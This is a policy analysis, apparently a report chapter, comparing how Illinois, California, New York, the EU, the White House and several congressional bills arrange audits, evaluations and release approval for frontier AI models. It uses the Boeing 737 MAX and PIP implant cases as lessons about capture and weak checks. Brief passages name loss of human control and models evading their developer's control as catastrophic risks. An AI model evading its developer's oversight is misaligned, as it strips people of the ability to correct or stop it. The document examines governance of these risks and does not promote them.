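### What the public and the state receive

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. A developer might still be tempted to claim, wrongly, that an embarrassing finding is a trade secret. As far as those concerns allow, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why. This power to redact is narrower than the general veto that Anthropic held over METR's review in early 2026.

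Greenberg Traurig writes that both the summary and the redacted report go to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency. The Act requires the developer to send only the redacted report. This difference hardly matters, since anyone can read the summary online.

The Act's audit provisions give the state no right to see the unredacted report. The two offices may see the report on request, but only "with redactions". A separate clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected that the state might sometimes have one. A developer might volunteer it, or the Attorney General might obtain it in a lawsuit. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

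The state will therefore usually depend on the developer's decisions about what to remove. Illinois auditors see the unredacted version of the developer's framework, so they could tell readers whether its redactions are justified, as METR did for Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. But the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished, and nobody outside the company has to check those redactions.

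### Fines without a veto

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be fined for failing to have the audit, publish a required document, report a serious incident, or follow its own framework, or for making a materially false statement about its risks.

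An unfavourable audit report could lead to a fine even though it isn't on this list, because the Attorney General could use a finding that the developer broke its framework as evidence of a listed violation.

The fines are small for the companies the Act covers. A first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the smallest one's annual revenue. An AAL-2 audit would probably cost at least as much as the maximum first fine, so a company might not lose money by skipping its first audit. But few well-known developers would want the publicity of a violation, and the fine for a second one could be three times as large.

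Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks may also encourage them to make vague promises, which are harder to break and harder to audit than precise ones. The Act partly counters this by requiring a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. A company that replaced a firm commitment with a vague one would have to explain the change publicly, but this requirement would not apply to a company whose framework was vague from the start unless it made a material change.

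The auditor has no power over releases. Audits happen once a year, regardless of when models launch, and a developer doesn't need a favourable report, or any report, before it deploys a model. The Act does forbid a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without one document, a current disclosure statement, but this contains the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and doesn't address the model's dangers. The Act would not require an auditor who found a serious danger to warn the state directly.

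OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This suggests that at least one leading developer finds annual audits acceptable. The endorsement is weaker evidence that the audits will be demanding, since OpenAI will choose its own auditor.

### California and New York without the audit clause

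Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as sharing a core template. California's SB 53 (enacted September 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (enacted December 2025) have the same main definitions and thresholds as the Illinois law. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

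California and New York require developers to disclose their use of outside assessors. A developer's framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none must say so, but can still release the model.

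These duties let a reader compare what a developer promises about outside testing in its framework with what it reports having done before a particular launch, and the developer can be fined for a false report. But neither state requires anyone outside the company to check the report against the test logs.

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required annual independent audits starting in 2026. Its audit clause called for an assessment of senior staff's authority and the lead auditor's signature, both of which later appeared in the Illinois law. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

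When New York Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, the bill required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators removed this requirement by amendment, and the version both houses passed in June instead required developers to review their own safety protocols annually. Later amendments, agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, brought the law closer to California's but did not restore the audit.

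It was reasonable to argue for waiting, because without enough qualified auditors or agreed criteria, a mandatory audit may produce little more than reassuring paperwork. Illinois addressed this concern by setting a date for mandatory audits 18 months after the governor signed the law. A set date gives audit firms a reason to train people and standards bodies a reason to write criteria, since they know that customers will need them. However, the most capable models of 2026 and 2027 will reach the market before the first mandatory audit.

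The Illinois requirement is likely to matter beyond the state, because a developer has one set of safety procedures and will not want to maintain a separate set for Illinois. Crowell & Moring argue that the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard. The Act also lets Illinois accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules, but only if the federal version includes incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the Act.

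### What the European code asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies.

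Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. The EU's code of practice goes further. Its signatories agree to test their models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders test them too. The tests cover four main risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

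An outside evaluator must know the relevant field, have experience testing models, be able to keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer must provide enough access, information and time for the work, and may not store or analyse the evaluator's test questions and results without permission.

Developers can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, usually one that has already gone through the code's process with acceptable results. The developer makes this comparison itself, using test scores and what it knows about the two models. The exception makes sense for a minor update but should rarely apply to a developer's most capable new model, because its added abilities are the reason for testing it.

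The other exception applies when the developer searches early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then proceed, but must account for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. This situation is plausible because there are so few qualified evaluators, and a developer in a hurry has little reason to search hard. Requiring an early search helps because it prevents a company from starting to look a week before launch and then claiming that nobody was available.

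Signatories send the results to the European Commission's AI Office in a model report, which must justify the absence of outsiders if none took part. The public may get only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. After release, signatories also give a number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer.

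The code therefore calls for an evaluation of the model, while Illinois calls for an audit of whether the company's managers followed their own rules. A European evaluator may discover that a model can help with a biological weapon but has no general duty to check the managers' compliance, and an Illinois auditor may never test the model. A developer that operates in both places will eventually need both an outside evaluator and an outside auditor, and each could use the other's findings.

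Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on outside evaluators. The Commission has its own powers to act against a company that breaks the code or the Act, and these now include fines.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the other signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. The two-page accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to make four commitments.

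The four layers are internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Mascellino reports that the controls should monitor models during training and after release, and should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also keep their models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.

The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan gives the deadlines that the White House published:

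| Commitment | What each company has to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

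The dates became public on 3 December, which left the companies four weeks to find an auditor. A company can find one quickly by hiring a firm it already knows, but that firm may also have the closest ties to the company. The board committees will probably hold their January meetings without a finished audit, since even an AAL-1 audit could take months. The December commitments set no deadline for auditors to finish.

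The accord creates no new legal duties. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord's text, however, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that three bills now before Congress would go further in regulating frontier models and that none would override stronger state laws.

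A voluntary promise can still have some effect. The six companies made theirs in public, with the president, and journalists can ask each of them in January who its auditor is. State law may help too. Illinois forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and California has a similar rule. A company that announced an independent audit of its safety controls but never had one could therefore face legal penalties for the false statement, even though the audit was voluntary.

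The accord lacks most of what would make the audits comparable, including a definition of an independent auditor. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them, which the accord does not prohibit. She also asks what happens when an evaluator finds a serious weakness and the developer disputes it or pushes for a narrower scope. The board committee could intervene, but the accord gives the auditor no right to take the finding outside the company.

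The audit criteria are also uncertain. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but the companies are writing the minimum standards for those controls. They have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might fill that role. Until common standards exist, one company could pass an audit against weaker standards than another company's.

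A developer covered by the Illinois law could use the accord to prepare for the mandatory audits. An auditor hired in December 2026 would have a year to learn how the company works before those audits begin. But the accord is unlikely to qualify as the federal substitute that Illinois would accept, because it is voluntary and none of its four commitments requires reporting incidents to a government. The developer would still need an auditor with no financial interest in the company, a signed report on compliance with Section 10, and a public version of that report.

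| | Who audits or evaluates | Against what | Who sees the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor that the developer hires and pays, every year from 2028 | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | The public and the state see a redacted report; the developer keeps the full one | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for skipping the audit or breaking the framework; none for a bad report in itself |
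| California SB 53 | No outsider has to; developers describe any they use | The developer's own framework | The public reads the developer's account | Fines of up to $1 million per violation for breaking the framework or making false statements |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No outsider has to; developers describe any they use | The developer's own framework | The public reads the developer's account | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
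| EU code of practice | Independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions | The code's rules for testing systemic risks | The AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary | The Commission can act under the AI Act |
| White House accord | An external auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | The company's own safety controls | A committee of the company's board | The committee ensures that the company fixes problems; no legal penalty |

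## Who has the power to permit or block a release

The developer decides whether to release a model unless a government claims that power or gives it to a private body. An auditor in Illinois cannot stop a launch after finding that the developer broke its own rules, nor can an outside evaluator in Europe after finding that the model is dangerous.

### The developer's power by default

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. The developer controls the weights, so its executives decide whether and when to release the model. They can also withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers. If they publish the weights, though, many people will soon have copies, which neither the company nor a government can recall.

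After a release, people harmed by a model may sue, and a state may fine a developer for breaking its safety framework. These threats may make executives more careful, but executives still decide how much caution to take.

### A voluntary order with an unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things.

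A classified set of tests measures how well AI models can hack, and a model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic espionage and code-breaking, decides which models cross the threshold. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

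The 30 days therefore come before the first release to selected outsiders, and the public may have to wait longer. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

A delay of a month or two matters when models improve this fast. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 7 per cent in 14 days, 16 per cent in 30 and 55 per cent in 90. A 90-day wait gives network defenders time to prepare, but a rival may catch up with the developer during it. The order's 30 days are a compromise between the defenders' need for time and the developer's need for speed.

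The order's threshold concerns only hacking, so the order might not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

The Center for American Progress cites reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System...*). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the progressive Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to release it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing.

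The groups accept that some parts may have to stay secret, but they want to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They warn that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them capture their regulator. Their case is strong, because small developers cannot prepare for a procedure they are not allowed to read, and the government could publish who decides, by when and on what grounds while keeping its hacking tests classified.

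### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. One was Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Export controls normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers but leave it available to Americans. A company with millions of online users may be unable to tell which of them are foreigners, which would explain why everyone lost access. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

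Next, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. OpenAI called the limited release the best way to work towards wider access, but objected to making such government control over access "the long-term default".

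The government reversed a release decision that Anthropic had already made. OpenAI formally made its own decision, and chose what the government wanted.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licence is permission that the law requires for an activity. The United States doesn't license AI models in this sense, and the June order disclaims any intention to, but several analysts argue that it now does so in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two episodes in June as confirmation of a prediction its author made when Trump signed the order. Lee had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) takes the news about GPT-5.6 as evidence of a policy for the whole industry.

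The argument depends on what companies learned in June. Once the government has pulled one product from the market, a competitor planning a launch will want to know whether its own product is safe from the same treatment. Even without a legal duty to do so, it will ask the government before launching and wait if the answer is no.

The government may also lack the legal authority to require a permit. Just Security, a forum for legal analysis, argues that a mandatory permit would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt without one. The Commerce Department instead used export controls, an existing authority, in a way that did not look like a permit. The Institute for Law & AI wants Congress to replace such improvised measures with legislation.

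Ordinary licensing systems publish their criteria, set deadlines, give reasons for refusals and allow appeals. The public can't see any of these in the government's interventions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* therefore calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, "arbitrary" and imposed after the fact. Axios describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. The analysts are right that the government can now in practice delay a leading company's model. But two interventions within a month, with no public rules that would help anyone predict a third, don't amount to a system.

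### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The Commission may first demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer must provide access through an API or other technical means, which can include source code.

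If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with the Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also require the developer to reduce that risk. Before requiring any of these measures, it may open a dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

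A developer that ignores such a request, breaks the Act or refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. An evaluator such as AISI has no comparable power to penalise developers and has to accept whatever access they offer.

But the Commission does not approve models. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold for systemic risk, and may then launch without waiting for an answer. The Commission can block or undo a release, but it must give reasons, and the EU's courts can review its decision. Its published rules and defined procedure will probably make it slower than the American government, which acted within days in June and published little about its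 criteria. A dangerous model could be on sale throughout an investigation.

### Private bodies that can keep a product off the market

In some European industries, a private company can prevent a sale by withholding a certificate that the manufacturer legally requires. These certificates come from notified bodies, which are organisations, often commercial testing firms, that a member state has assessed as competent to check products and reported to the European Commission.

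The AI Act uses notified bodies for some "high-risk" AI systems, which are mostly defined by their use. How a provider shows that its system conforms to the Act depends on the kind of system:

| AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Systems used in hiring, education, credit, policing, border control, courts or critical infrastructure | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies recognised EU standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
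| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices or lifts | Whoever the law for that product requires, often a notified body |
| General-purpose models | No notified body; the Commission supervises the developer |

The Act lets providers of most high-risk systems do their own assessments, so a company that sells software for sorting job applications writes its own declaration. For biometric systems that the police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority replaces the notified body. Certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

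These rules were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late.

Under the EU AI Act, a notified body may examine a medical device that contains a frontier model, but the model itself does not need the body's approval. The Act lets private certifiers block certain uses of AI and leaves oversight of the most capable models to a public authority.

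### Licensed verifiers and what their certificate buys

Some American proposals would give private bodies a larger role in assessing frontier models. The government would license them as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would use their own methods to assess developers against a public goal. An IVO could lose its licence for poor work.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a developer certified by an authorised private body would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of the model. Under early versions of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, certification would similarly have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits for injury or property damage.

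If a certificate protects developers from lawsuits, they have a reason to seek one even when no law requires it. But if the certifier was wrong and someone is harmed as a result, the victim may lose a claim that would otherwise have succeeded. Developers would also pay more for a lenient certifier if the certificate saved them hundreds of millions of dollars in lawsuits. The protection would be easier to defend if developers lost it for hiding evidence from the certifier, and if the certifier could be held liable for careless work.

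Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that verification methods would improve faster if verifiers competed than if a law fixed one method. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory vetting and describes vetting by an independent verification organisation (IVO) and by CAISI, the government's testing centre, as two of the strongest options.

### Three bills in Congress

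Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced *The FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, after months of negotiation with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan has since revised it. On 19 November, she released a summary and promised the full text later, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. On the same day, three other House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The third proposal is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and none of the three is law.

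Hashim and colleagues find the same basic structure in all three: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a government power to block dangerous models. The three differ on who tests the models and whether a developer needs approval in advance.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
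| Who tests | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Allowed unless the government intervenes | Requires approval | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised version of a bill introduced in July | Introduced | Discussion draft |

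The July version of FRONTIER gives the most detailed picture of how private verification and public power could fit together. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out tiers of duties, under which large developers would need an annual compliance audit. A large developer is one with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. This definition would cover some of the young companies that Illinois exempts, because it counts spending as well as revenue.

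A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one that the model's expected benefits outweigh. This safety determination is difficult because an IVO may know how often a model helps with a cyberattack but have no special authority to decide how many deaths a faster search for medicines would justify.

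The verifier could not block a model itself, but if it concluded that one posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

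The July bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, an action like the one against Anthropic would have required written reasons and an expiry date, at least if the government cited such a risk. The government might still have used export controls and cited a different concern.

The July version of the bill barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, and its sponsors aimed that clause at laws such as the one in Illinois. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

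SAFE AI would go furthest. Government evaluators would test models before employees or customers used them. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models' abilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

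CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced on 15 September 2026 that the company supports parts of FRONTIER, and that OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. He was referring to the July version, which would have replaced several state regimes with a single federal one. His statement does not show that OpenAI accepts the revised bill, under which it could face both state and federal regimes.

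Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a bill drafted by Anthropic. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

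Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He has a point, since a law that lists the grounds for blocking a model may rule out all others. Such a list would also protect developers from a government that invents its reasons, so the number of grounds it includes matters a great deal. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators have discussed another draft, which would add a duty of care for AI companies but override state laws.

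### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can fly it, but manufacturers' employees have long done much of the checking. The FAA authorises a company to run a unit whose members make official findings on the agency's behalf while the company pays their salaries. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

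The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

A 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee found that Boeing had known since 2012 that one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to react to the software in a simulator, a result he considered catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

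Delegation explains only part of the failure. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements, a task the agency had not delegated. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the planes keep flying and grounded them only three days after the second crash, when many other countries already had. The FAA had the legal power to ground them sooner and an analysis that justified doing so, but it trusted Boeing to finish a repair in time.

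Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual members of a manufacturer's unit, and the law forbids the company to interfere with their work.

A frontier developer's evaluation team would be in the same position if a government accepted its findings as official. No current proposal goes that far. SAFE AI would instead put government employees inside the company, with the kind of access Boeing's employees have, but the company would not pay their salaries. They could still grow too close to the developer, but it could not dismiss them.

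### The certificate on PIP's implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, needed approval from a notified body under European law. It chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which began certifying PIP's quality system in 1997. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

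TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland never had an implant tested or examined the company's purchasing records, which might have shown how little medical gel PIP bought.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that the law of the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was negligent. Even if it met all its legal duties, its certificate could not have protected the patients, because the law did not require the checks most likely to expose a fraud.

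The EU tightened its rules on medical devices in 2017. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of products.

PIP is a warning for any AI certificate based mainly on documents that the developer selects. FRONTIER's rule that verifiers may see records at any time would address only part of this problem, because developers would still choose which licensed verifier to use.

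### The case for government approval

Governments have a claim that companies and certifiers lack to permit or block a release. When a model could cause a catastrophe, people who never bought it bear part of the risk, and the only decision-makers they can vote out are elected officials. A government agency also earns nothing from a launch and may have secret intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon.

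Government capacity is less of an obstacle than it may seem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market of assessors built from nothing. But it warns about a proposal under which CAISI must evaluate each model but cannot block its release, and the developer may launch if CAISI misses its deadline. Such a rule depends on the agency having enough staff to finish its evaluations on time. To compete with frontier developers for experts, the agency will need to pay far more than governments usually do.

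Critics worry more about political misuse than slowness. The James Madison Institute argues that a government that stands between a company and its revenue can extract concessions, which might begin with safety and end with what a model may say about the president. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates this concern. After Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under another law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Nobody outside the government can easily tell whether the dispute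 affected the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June.

Defenders of government approval reply that the remedy is a better law. A statute can require written reasons, limit how long an order lasts and give the developer a quick hearing, as the July version of FRONTIER did. Abuse would then be harder to hide but still possible. An official could punish a company with an order that was bound to fail in court, because a company that wins after six weeks has still lost six weeks of sales.

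Government access also concentrates power, even when the procedure is fair. Under the June order, the NSA, which itself breaks into foreign computer systems, decides which models are best at hacking, and the government can use them before almost anyone else. The order provides for limits on how the government may use the models, but voters cannot check them because the framework is unpublished.

### The case for private certification

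Private verifiers can pay market salaries, hire specialists quickly and work in several countries. If one of them does poor work, the government can revoke its licence and developers can go to another. They also make it harder for an official to block a model in order to punish the company that made it, because the official would first have to persuade a verifier to find fault with the model.

PIP shows the weakness of the idea, because verifiers would compete for clients who prefer a lenient one. The licence is meant to correct this, because a verifier that approves a dangerous model would lose its business. But that penalty would come late, since catastrophic failures may be so rare that a lenient verifier could earn fees for a decade before anyone noticed. There might also be only two or three verifiers, because they would have very few developers to serve, and a government would hesitate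 to close one.

FRONTIER's sponsors seem to have anticipated some of this. The July version required an annual report to Congress on how independent the verifiers were from the AI industry. That report would document capture but not prevent it. The bill's summary does not include the remedies with better evidence behind them, such as assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund. Private verifiers would be safer as a source of evidence than as the final authority, because the government could still act on what it learns elsewhere if they miss something.

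### The case for leaving the decision to developers

Developers know their models best, and they can stop a launch within an hour. Some have held models back without being ordered to. Their defenders add that outsiders make serious mistakes by being too cautious, because officials get blamed when an approved product does harm but rarely when a useful one is delayed. RANE warns that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation and let Chinese competitors take the market.

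A developer deciding whether to release a model weighs its own losses, but most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on others. Lawsuits narrow that gap for ordinary harms, but they can't for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, since a bankrupt company pays its victims only a fraction of what it owes. Competition makes the problem worse, as developers themselves concede when they explain why they will not pause alone.

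Developer discretion is easy to defend for most releases, but hard for the few models that might cause a catastrophe. The argument that state review would help foreign competitors catch up is more difficult to dismiss, but it depends on how long the review takes. A few weeks would reduce a lead only slightly, whereas a review without a deadline could eliminate it.

### Who has to prove what

The choice between these arrangements matters most when the evidence is unclear. For example, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking.

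A system of prior approval like MONITOR's keeps a model off the market until the developer has shown that it is safe enough, while a system of emergency orders like FRONTIER's leaves it on the market until the government has shown that it is dangerous enough. Two regulators with the same test results and the same view of the risk could therefore reach opposite outcomes. Prior approval suits irreversible dangers, such as the release of weights that help people make biological weapons. Emergency orders make more sense when a model runs on the developer's own servers and its likely harms would be limited and visible early, because the developer can switch it off.
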